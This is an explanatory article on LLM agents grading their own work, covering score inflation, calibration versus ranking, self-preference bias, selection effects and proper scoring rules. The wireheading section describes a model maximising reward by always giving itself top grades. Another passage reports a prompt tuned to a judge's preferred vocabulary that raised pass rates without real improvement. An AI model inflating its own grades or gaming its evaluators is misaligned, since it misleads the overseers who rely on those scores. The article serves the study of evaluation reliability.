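# Self-Grading by LLM Agents: When Scores Assigned Inside a Pipeline Overstate Quality

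## How agent pipelines use scores that agents assign

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. Developers turn an LLM into an agent by running it in a loop, with instructions and tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. They often combine several agents, or several calls to one model, into a pipeline, where the output of one is the input of another. In many pipelines, one agent produces work and another scores it, and the same model runs both. Self-grading is when a model scores work that it produced, and the concern is that these scores are too high.

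Suppose a company sells a weekly market summary. A writer agent drafts it, and a reviewer agent scores the draft from 0 to 10 and adds comments. An orchestrating agent, which assigns the tasks and collects the results, sends drafts that score 8 or above to customers and returns the rest to the writer. The reviewer gives one draft an 8, but a careful human editor would have given it a 6. The editor's 6 is the ground truth here, the measure of quality used to check the reviewer's score. For other work, the ground truth might be a hidden set of software tests or an answer key. The effect of the two extra points depends on how the pipeline uses the score.

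### Five uses of a score

The pipeline may report the score to a user. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, shows a green, yellow or red confidence rating at the start of a session, after it has made a plan and whenever it answers a question about the code. An inflated rating leads the user to check the work less than they should. Devin also asks clarifying questions when its confidence is below green, so it doesn't ask them if the rating is green when it should be yellow.

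In the market-summary pipeline, the score decides whether a draft passes. Commercial platforms offer the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a Claude platform feature, describes a grader that checks a finished file against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A result of "satisfied" ends the work, and "needs_revision" starts another round. Anthropic has also built a planner, generator and evaluator system in which a single criterion below a hard threshold fails the work. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) point out in *Outcomes*, a tutorial for the Claude feature, that a grader that is too strict causes one extra loop, while a grader that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version still in place. If the market-summary reviewer adds two points to every draft, the company can restore its old standard by raising the passing score from 8 to 10. But if the reviewer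 adds three points to a draft worth 5 and none to a draft worth 8, both score 8 and no passing score can separate them.

A pipeline can also use scores to choose among drafts, with the writer producing several and the pipeline keeping the one that scores highest. Adding two points to every score does no harm because the order stays the same, but uneven inflation can cause harm when a weak but plausible draft gains more than a sound one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used self-assigned scores in this way with a model that writes mathematical proofs. They ran 32 independent attempts at each problem and kept the proof that the model itself had scored highest. The chosen proofs did significantly better than the average attempt, so the scores did help to rank the work. However, the developers had trained the model specifically to score itself accurately, and they measured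 the improvement with a verifier from the same training programme.

Pipelines also use scores to guide revision, sending the score and its comments back to the writer agent. GitHub's Copilot coding agent reviews and improves its own changes before it opens a pull request, the formal proposal to merge code into a project. Nowicki and Bhat give the record of one such loop, in which a writer agent drafted a brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The grader found that the first draft covered only five of seven required topics. It rejected the second because a company's loss figure came from a press release filed with the US securities regulator, and the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed. If the rubric had asked only for figures from a named operator, the grader would have accepted the press release. The default failure, they warn,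 "is a grader that approves everything". An inflated score stops the loop early and leaves the writer with fewer identified faults to fix.

Finally, pipelines use these scores as training rewards, the numbers that training pushes a model to increase. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes a model for reasoning about sound that judges its own work. The model produces a group of candidate chains of reasoning, and a copy of it compares them in pairs. Each candidate's average result is multiplied by a weight and added to a reward for the correct answer. Comparing candidates cancels out a general tendency to score generously, but not a bias toward a certain kind of reasoning. An inflated reward has a more lasting effect than an inflated score at a gate, which affects only one piece of work. Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, and the change stays in the model for every later task.

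### Degrees of "self"

"The model graded its own work" covers several arrangements, and they differ in how much the grader shares with the author.

A model can write a draft and score it in the same reply. Shao and colleagues tried this before they trained their model for self-evaluation, and found that it tended to call its proofs correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. The score can also come later in the same conversation, when someone asks the model to rate a draft that appears in the transcript as its own earlier message. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) calls these same-turn and previous-turn attribution, and compares both with a baseline in which a user presents the work to the same model in a new conversation.

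That baseline is a fresh context, in which the reviewer sees the draft but has no memory of writing it or of the reasoning, dead ends and shortcuts behind it. The grader in Anthropic's feature works this way. A different model from the same family, such as a smaller or larger one, is more independent, and a model from a different developer is more independent still. But Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) note in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train on similar data and on one another's outputs.

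Product descriptions rarely make these degrees clear. "A separate reviewer agent" is often the same model with a different prompt, though the phrase suggests a second opinion. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) uses the term "homogeneous workflow" for a pipeline whose agents all share one base model and differ only in their instructions, tools and position. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, finds this design in several well-known frameworks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists three ways to build a critic under a single name: the same model with a different prompt, a different model, or a tool such as a test suite. A reader who knows only that a pipeline "has a critic" cannot tell which of these it uses.

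Descriptions of the Claude feature differ on whether its grading is independent. The grader's feedback to the writer begins with "An independent grader found". According to Nowicki and Bhat, the platform starts the grader with the same model and tools as the writer. The grader is independent only in that it has a separate conversation. Anthropic's documentation describes the agent in this same loop as "self-evaluating".

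### Inflation, calibration and discrimination

Inflation is the average assigned score minus the average ground truth, on the same scale. An 8 out of 10 for "quality" has no ground truth until somebody settles what an 8 should mean, so most careful studies ask the model for a probability that the work will pass some test. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, for instance, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents how likely a piece of code was to solve its task, and subtracted the actual success rate from the average estimate. They call the difference overconfidence, which is the same quantity as inflation.

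Suppose a reviewer rates each of ten outputs 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of passing, and five pass. Inflation is the average score minus the average ground truth, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 80% of the outputs rated 0.8 should pass. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines it by grouping scores into bins (0.7 to 0.8, 0.8 to 0.9 and so on) and averaging the absolute gap between the mean score and the pass rate in each bin, weighted by the number of outputs in the bin. All ten outputs in the example fall into one bin with a gap of 0.3, so ECE is also 0.3. ECE and the inflation figure differ when a reviewer rates some work too high and other work too low, because these errors offset each other in the inflation figure but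 add up in ECE.

Neither number measures discrimination, which is whether the scores rank good work above bad. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen output that passed has a higher score than a randomly chosen output that failed. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives the formula with half credit for ties. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. In the example, there are 25 ways to pair a passing output with a failing one, and every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 12.5 out of 25, or 0.5.

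An obvious fix is to subtract 0.3 from every score. The table shows the result, and also shows a different reviewer who gives 0.9 to the five good outputs and 0.8 to the five bad ones.

| Scores | Average score | Inflation | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all ten | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for all ten, after subtracting 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the good five, 0.8 for the bad five | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1 |

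Subtracting the inflation corrects the average score and brings ECE to zero, but the scores remain useless for deciding which five outputs to ship. The reviewer in the bottom row has the worst inflation and calibration of the three, yet it is the only one worth having in a pipeline, because a threshold of 0.85 passes all the good outputs and no others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with an imagined code reviewer that gives about 70% to everything. The reviewer's percentages may be right on average, but they don't help a team decide which findings to trust.

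Rescaling an agent's scores can correct their calibration without improving how well they rank successes above failures. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with a fitted curve, which cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC of the original estimates was only 0.58, and a rescaling that keeps the scores in order cannot raise it. A report of either good calibration or good ranking therefore doesn't establish the other. For example, Cognition's statement that Devin's ratings correlate highly with task success is about ranking and doesn't show how often tasks rated green succeed.

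### Three biases behind a high score

A reviewer's score may be too high for several reasons, three of which have easily confused names. In this literature, a judge is a language model that scores outputs in an experiment or a benchmark. Leniency is a judge's tendency to score everyone's work too high. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from others. Self-attribution bias is a change in a model's rating of the same work when the conversation makes the work appear to be the model's own.

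A judge's leniency alone can determine whether an output passes a quality gate, whether or not the judge wrote it. *Agent Capsules* (2026) describes a pipeline with a quality floor of 0.75 and reports that one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same outputs about 0.17 lower than another, GPT-4o. Claude's scores averaged 0.725, so an output of average quality would fall below the floor if Claude judged it and clear it comfortably if GPT-4o did.

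Measuring self-preference requires separating it from general leniency. Pombal and colleagues divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failing outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 30% of everyone else's has a ratio of 1, so it is lenient but shows no self-preference. If it passes 30% of its own and 20% of the others', the ratio is 1.5. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from scientists' real requests, instead takes the gap between the scores a judge gives itself and those it gives everyone else, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' scores to remove any real difference in quality. The strictest judge on its panel was markedly less strict with itself.

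Comparing ratings of different authors' work cannot reveal self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues instead move the same text, word for word, from the user's side of the conversation to the model's side, so any change in the rating comes from the presentation. A fresh context therefore removes the cue behind self-attribution bias but does not change self-preference or leniency. A reviewer model from another developer should avoid most of the self-preference but may be just as lenient.

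Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell good work from generous grading. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) write a score as the sum of three terms: one that rises with true performance, the rater's bias, and noise. With a single rater, the operator sees performance and bias combined in one number. A row of 8s from a reviewer of market summaries is equally consistent with a good writer and a generous reviewer. Ren and Ahn conclude that an evaluation needs several calibrated raters.

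### Why builders use self-grading

The case for self-grading is mostly practical. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of evaluation by language models, says that evaluators previously had to choose between human raters, who understand the work but cannot keep up with the volume, and automatic metrics, which handle any volume but miss much of the meaning. A model can assess meaning and is cheap to run. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, a standard review of one code change cost 23 cents. The charging-station brief went through three drafts and three gradings in just under thirteen minutes.

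Using the same model to produce and review the work saves even more. A builder needs no second supplier, and a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse computation already stored for it. This makes asking in the same conversation the cheapest form of review to build, but also one of the least independent. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge its appeal but advise against it, because their experiments link that format to worse monitoring.

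Some tasks have no ground truth. A proof has no final answer to look up, as Shao and colleagues observe, and a market summary has no test suite. Pombal and colleagues remark that ground truth is typically unavailable, which is why people use model judges. This also makes inflation awkward to study. To measure it exactly, Pombal and colleagues had to begin with tasks that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes its tests. A builder could have used the program for those tasks and skipped the reviewer. For medical conversations, which no such program can check, their reference was a majority vote of five of the models under test, one from each family. They note that this makes self-preference look smaller than it is.

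## Theory: why a self-assigned score can exceed the quality it reports

A reviewer's scores can be too high even if it doesn't favor its own work. This happens whenever the wrong outputs it approves outnumber the right ones it rejects, or when a pipeline keeps only the draft with the highest score. Training can make the problem worse if it rewards high scores, or reduce it if it rewards accurate ones.

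### Approving wrong work

Suppose a writer agent produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are right. A reviewer approves 95% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones, so it approves 57 right outputs and 24 wrong ones, 81 in all. Of the approved outputs, 70% are right. If the pipeline reports its approval rate as its success rate, it reports 81%, although only 60% of all the outputs are right. The difference of 21 percentage points comes from the 24 mistaken approvals minus the 3 mistaken rejections, out of 100 outputs.

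Weaker work produces more inflation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the expected approval rate as a function of the true success rate θ. For this reviewer it is 0.95θ + 0.60(1 − θ). A writer that succeeds only 20% of the time gets an approval rate of 67%, so the inflation more than doubles, to 0.47. The approval rate equals the success rate at 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. Above that point the same reviewer slightly understates success, because it rejects more right outputs than it approves wrong ones. This assumes that each output is simply right or wrong, and that the reviewer's approval rates for right and wrong outputs stay fixed as the mix changes.

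Self-grading mainly affects the 60% figure. A second look may catch an arithmetic error regardless of which model made it. But if the writer used the wrong definition of a financial ratio because its model learned it that way, a reviewer running the same model will probably accept it. If the reviewer approved only 30% of another model's wrong outputs, it would approve 69 outputs out of 100, and 83% of those would be right.

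Adding a second reviewer and passing only what both approve helps to the extent that their errors differ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of wrong items that two reviewers both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts alone and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For two reviewers that each accept 60% of wrong outputs, this comes to 0.36 + 0.24ρ. The table applies it to the 100 outputs, assuming that both reviewers approve 95% of the right ones and that their errors on those have the same correlation.

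| Correlation of errors | Wrong outputs both approve (of 40) | Right outputs both approve (of 60) | Share of approved outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 54.2 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 74% |
| 1 | 24 | 57 | 70% |

When the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing. About one in five approved outputs is still wrong even when the errors are fully independent, because both reviewers are lenient. A stricter second reviewer can help more than an independent one. If it accepts only 30% of wrong outputs, the pair accepts 29% of them even at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 36% for two independent reviewers that each accept 60%.

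### Recovering the true success rate

A builder who knows both of the reviewer's rates can run the calculation backwards. If every output were wrong, the approval rate would be 0.60, and if every output were right, it would be 0.95. The observed rate of 0.81 lies between them, and its position gives the success rate:

(0.81 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.60.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges and estimate the two rates from a calibration set, which is a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

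The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.35 almost triples any error in the approval rate. With 100 outputs, an approval rate of 81% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the corrected rate's is about 11. The 95% interval runs from roughly 38% to 82%, even if the builder knows the reviewer's rates exactly.

Error rates measured on the wrong sample cause a worse problem. Suppose the builder measured the reviewer on other models' work, where it approved 40% of wrong outputs, and then used that figure for the model's own work. The formula would give (0.81 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 75%, and most of the inflation would remain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be, using two small models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge,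 Mistral Large, barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did noticeably better on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points.

The formula is undefined for a reviewer that approves everything, because it gives zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a judge in a deployed transaction system flagged no failures in one batch. Without human labels, this result put no limit on the true failure rate.

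Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing its bias can cut the ground-truth labels needed by more than half. This limit will usually apply to a self-grading pipeline whose reviewer is a copy of the writer.

Agreement among judges cannot replace the labels either. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives draft A an 8 and draft B a 6. The drafts may deserve those scores, or both may deserve a 6 and every judge overrates A by two points. Both possibilities produce the same scores, so no analysis of the scores can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires an outside measurement or an assumption about how the errors behave.

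Logical consistency checks sometimes provide a little outside information. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without an answer key. In one of their examples, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. The check catches the 6 pairs in which they also accept the true claim. It misses the 4 in which they reject the true claim, because those answers look just like confident correct ones.

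### Choosing the highest-scored draft

Scores that are right on average can still overstate the quality of the draft that a pipeline selects. Suppose a writer produces 8 drafts, and each draft's score is its quality plus an error. Quality is measured relative to the average draft, and quality and error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are independent of quality and of one another. Because the errors have mean 0, the scores do not overstate quality on average across all 8 drafts.

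The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. The largest of eight standard normal values averages 1.42, so the highest score averages 1.42 × 1.41, or about 2.0. Quality accounts for half of the variance in scores, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.0, and its score overstates that by about 1.0.

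Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. A draft can score highest because it is good or because the reviewer's error favored it, so the winner tends to be both better than average and overrated. Selection is still worthwhile in this example, since the winner is one standard deviation better than the average draft. A reviewer that made no errors would have picked one 1.42 standard deviations better. With 32 drafts instead of 8, the expected score rises to 2.9 and the expected quality to 1.5, so the overstatement grows too.

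How much of the winner's score reflects its quality depends on reliability, Arbuzov's (2026) term in *Decision System Engineering* for the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. Here reliability is one half. If the errors were half as large, it would be 0.8, and the winner would score about 1.6 with a quality of about 1.3. With the original errors but eight equally good drafts, reliability would be zero, and the winner would still score 1.42 above the average, all of it error. A pipeline that samples one model eight times with the same prompt and gets very similar drafts may be close to this last case.

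Treating the errors as independent is a strong assumption when one reviewer scores eight versions of the same text. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) allows for an error that all candidates share. A shared error shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which draft wins. If half of the error variance in the example were shared, the expected overstatement would fall from 1.0 to about 0.6. Any general leniency in the reviewer would add to that overstatement.

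Hu and Tang also measured the effect without a judge. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, tried four rewrites at a time on a small set of questions with known answers, and kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction. The only source of error was chance in the small sample of questions. The final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the sample had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. For changes accepted in the first round on 16 questions, their formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and they observed 9.1, although the predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

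A quality gate also favors drafts that the reviewer has scored too high, even if the pipeline never compares drafts. Suppose every draft of the weekly market summary has a true quality of 7, the passing score is 8, and the reviewer's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one draft in six will pass. If the pipeline keeps requesting drafts until one passes, accepted drafts will score 8.5 on average, though their true quality is still 7.

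Averaging several reviewers' scores before choosing reduces the overstatement, but again only to the extent that their errors differ. In the example with 8 drafts, using four reviewers instead of one lowers the winner's expected overstatement from 1.0 to 0.3 if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.7, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below about 0.6. Arbuzov gives a more extreme case of twelve evaluators whose lasting biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts the random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's but barely reduces the bias, about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

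Afrin and Shihab prove a limit that doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed. The expected overstatement from choosing among K candidates is at most the reviewers' constant bias plus √(2v ln K), where v bounds the variance of the averaged error. The errors may be correlated across candidates and with quality, but large errors must be no more common than a normal distribution would allow. For 8 drafts with v = 1 and no constant bias, the limit is 2.0, twice the value in the worked example.

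### When the grade is the reward

So far the writer has had no incentive to score highly, but using the score as a training reward creates one. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) analyses the simplest version of this setup. "Wireheading" means interfering with the measurement of a reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres pressed a lever for stimulation and neglected food.

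In a self-grading decision process, the model receives a prompt and the history so far, then produces an answer a and a grade g between 0 and 1. The model's reward is g. The designer cares about the true quality of a, but that quality is not part of the reward. Training aims to maximize the total of present and future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

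The proof needs three assumptions:

- Giving the top grade always yields the maximum reward of 1.
- Honest work yields at most some amount r on average, with r below 1, because the model is not perfect.
- The top grade is available in every situation.

A model that always gives itself 1 collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No behaviour can collect more, since no single reward exceeds 1. Now let the model grade honestly once and behave as profitably as possible from then on. It collects at most r at the first step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference between the two totals is at least

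1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r,

which is positive. Honest grading therefore costs the model at least 1 − r every time it happens, whatever the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.6, always giving the top grade is worth 10, one honest step followed by top grades is worth at most 9.6, and permanent honesty is worth at most 6.

The result describes the best available behaviour under this reward, which a given training run may not find. It also doesn't imply that answers must get worse. The reward doesn't depend on a, so a good answer and nonsense earn the same reward if both get the top grade. Mixing in some ground truth would restore a reason to answer well, but the agent would still gain by inflating its grade. If the reward were half the grade and half the true result, raising the grade from 0.6 to 1 would add 0.2 to the reward with no penalty.

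The most important assumption for real pipelines is that the model sets its own grade directly. If a separate reviewer sets it, the writer can influence the grade only through the text it submits, and the proof applies only if some kind of text always gets full marks. When Africa and Ting trained two small models that set their own grades, they found strong grade inflation. They caution that even if the grade is removed from the reward, a more capable model might still inflate it because of its other consequences, such as whether developers deploy the model.

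### Rewarding accurate grades

A different reward makes honest grading the best policy. Let y be 1 if the answer succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the true chance of success. Pay the model −(g − y)², a penalty that grows with the distance between the grade and the outcome. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed. With probability p the penalty is (1 − g)², and otherwise it is g², so the expected reward is

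−p(1 − g)² − (1 − p)g² = −(g − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on g, and it reaches its maximum of zero when g = p. A model with a 60% chance of success loses 0.24 on average if it outputs 0.6, and 0.40 if it outputs 1. Rewards that are highest on average when g = p are called proper scoring rules.

Used alone, this reward has an odd flaw. An answer certain to fail, with a grade of 0, loses nothing, so it beats an honest attempt with a 60% chance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, repair this by adding y to the reward, which adds p to its expected value. The total becomes

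p − (g − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (g − p)².

The expected reward is still highest when the model grades itself p, its chance of success, and that reward is p². Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.64, while claiming certainty at p = 0.6 lowers it from 0.36 to 0.20. Improving the work and grading it honestly therefore both increase the expected reward.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) proves that a logarithmic reward, ln g after a success and ln(1 − g) after a failure, is also largest on average at g = p. But its penalties have no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues show that adding a fixed bonus for success may then fail to encourage better answers. With a bonus of 1, an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success and a grade of 0.6 receives about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a grade of 0 receives 0. A larger bonus shrinks the range of success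 probabilities where this happens but never removes it.

The form of the bonus also matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the analysis to bonuses that vary with stated confidence. For example, if a success earns the stated confidence g instead of a flat 1, and p is the true chance of success, the expected reward is pg − (g − p)² − p(1 − p). This is largest at g = 1.5p, so a model with a 60% chance of success would maximize its expected reward by claiming 90%.

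All of these rewards depend on ground truth for y from outside the model. If the pipeline uses the lenient reviewer's verdict instead, the mathematics still works, but p becomes the chance of approval. The writer's outputs were right 60% of the time and approved 81% of the time, so if it cannot tell its better outputs from its worse ones, its best grade for each is 0.81. Training would produce grades that accurately predict the reviewer's approval but overstate correctness as much as the reviewer does.

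### Weights, selection and prompts

Training can raise a model's scores by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A pipeline can also raise scores by choosing among outputs, or by revising the instructions, examples or memory it gives the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats all three methods as ways of changing which outputs the system is likely to deliver. For each, inflation (called the "proxy gap" in the paper) is the expected score minus the expected true reward.

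A method that moves further from the model's original behaviour plausibly creates more inflation, and Wahi proves two limited results about this. First, if evaluator error at a given distance from the original behaviour never exceeds a known limit, a method that stays within that distance has a gap no larger than the limit. Second, if one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst possible gap is at least as large as the other's. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

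Neither result makes distance a reliable guide to the actual gap, because the gap also depends on whether the change moves toward or away from the evaluator's mistakes. In a small counterexample, a model produces three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the evaluator mistakenly gives full marks to the second. One method moves the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280, and the gap falls from 0.33 to 0.15 because the overrated output becomes rarer. Another raises the overrated output's probability to 0.40 by lowering the third's. Its divergence is only 0.013, but the gap rises to 0.40.

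Wahi's larger example, which has five possible outputs, shows that choosing from more drafts can make the result worse. The most common output is worthless, and a single draft has an average true value of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator is roughly right about the three common outputs but badly overrates the two rare ones, which are poor. It gives its top score to one of these, an output worth 0.10 that appears about once in 200 drafts. Choosing the best-scored of 8 drafts raises the average true value to 0.68. With 100 drafts, the selected draft's average score rises to 0.95, but its average true value falls to 0.29, slightly worse than taking one draft at random. With thousands of drafts, the output worth 0.10 is selected almost every time. In the normal example, more drafts always improved the selected one because large errors were no more likely than large differences in quality.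 Here the evaluator's largest errors are on bad outputs, and those outputs are more likely to appear and be selected as the number of drafts grows.

When Wahi moves the evaluator's worst mistake to the most common output, choosing among drafts does harm from the start. A modest change of the kind that stands in for a revised prompt also does harm, raising the expected score to 0.87 while the true value drops to 0.04. Limiting how far a prompt may change therefore does not protect against an error close to the model's ordinary behaviour. Restricting the number of edited words does not limit the change in behaviour either, since one line of instructions can alter every output. Prompts do have an advantage, because people can read the revision and undo it.

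Wahi reports no new experiments with language models, and the framework's five-output example doesn't show how often real evaluators have such defects. Wahi cites one production case. A revised prompt used the vocabulary that a model judge preferred, and the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

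### What theory leaves to measurement

The formulas require measurements of how large reviewers' errors are and how far different reviewers share them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine models from seven families shared errors. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges are as informative as about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best single member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

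How often models share errors varies a good deal with the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. On two of the six, the answers were actually right but in an unexpected format. On the other four, the models had all adopted the same mistaken convention or assumption.

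Error correlation also varies with the models, though switching developers may help less than builders hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models within and across families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity as it judged a claim. The error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because much of it comes from each model's own error rate. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

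These studies give different models the same items to judge. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text another wrote. For self-grading, the relevant measure is how often a model approves its own wrong outputs compared with equally wrong outputs from other models.

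## Experiments comparing a model's verdicts on its own and others' work

Early experiments found that language models prefer their own writing, but couldn't show how much of the preference was deserved. Later experiments compared outputs of equal quality and found that most of the apparent favouritism had other causes. Often the model's own answer was better. In other cases the model couldn't solve the problem, so it couldn't judge anyone's answer to it. After these corrections, many models still prefer their own work, though less strongly, and some mark their own work down.

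### Self-recognition and familiar text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person. They asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 and other models identified their own summaries more often than chance and tended to prefer them. Training models to recognise their own text better also increased this preference, which suggests that models favour their work because they recognise it.

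Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered an explanation that doesn't need recognition. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the text before it. If the n tokens of a text have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave each token a probability of 1/10, the text has a perplexity of 10. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generates text by choosing likely tokens. Wataoka and colleagues found that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than human raters did, whether or not the models had written it.

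If this is right, hiding the author's name from a reviewer won't remove the preference. The reviewer should also favor, to some extent, a related model that writes in a similar way.

### Preference that the work deserves

Suppose a model's answer is better than another model's in 70 of 100 comparisons. A fair judge should pick it 70 times, so a model that picks its own answer 70% of the time may have no bias. News summaries have no answer key, which makes it hard to tell how often a preference is correct.

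*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programming tasks with tests (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each judged their own answers against those of the same seven other models. They judged every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer based on its position.

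More accurate models chose their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on all three tasks. To see whether those choices were right, Chen and colleagues looked only at comparisons where exactly one answer was correct. On the mathematics problems, when the largest Qwen model chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. They call a model's preference for its own correct answer "legitimate self-preference".

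They then measured harmful self-preference, which is how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right. For the same Qwen model, the rate was 86% on mathematics and 73% on factual knowledge.

These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. For example, a judge might make 100 comparisons between its own answer and another model's, with exactly one correct answer in each. Its own answer is correct in 90 of them, and it chooses itself in 88 of those. In the other 10, it wrongly chooses itself 8 times. Then 88 of its 96 votes for itself are legitimate, or 92%, yet its harmful rate is 80%. A builder might be satisfied with this judge for choosing which of two models to deploy, but should worry about the 80% if they want a reviewer to catch its own model's mistakes.

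### A control for questions the judge can't solve

A high harmful rate still doesn't prove favouritism. A model usually answers a question wrongly because it finds the question hard, so it may also fail to recognise a correct answer, whoever wrote it. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time. If it works through the problem again and repeats its mistake, it will choose that answer nearly every time, but it would do the same if another model had written it.

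A little algebra shows where this problem enters. Let y be 1 when the judge's own answer deserves to win and 0 when it doesn't, and let s be the probability that the judge votes for itself. The judge's excess votes for itself are

E[s] − P(y = 1) = P(y = 0) · E[s | y = 0] − P(y = 1) · E[1 − s | y = 1].

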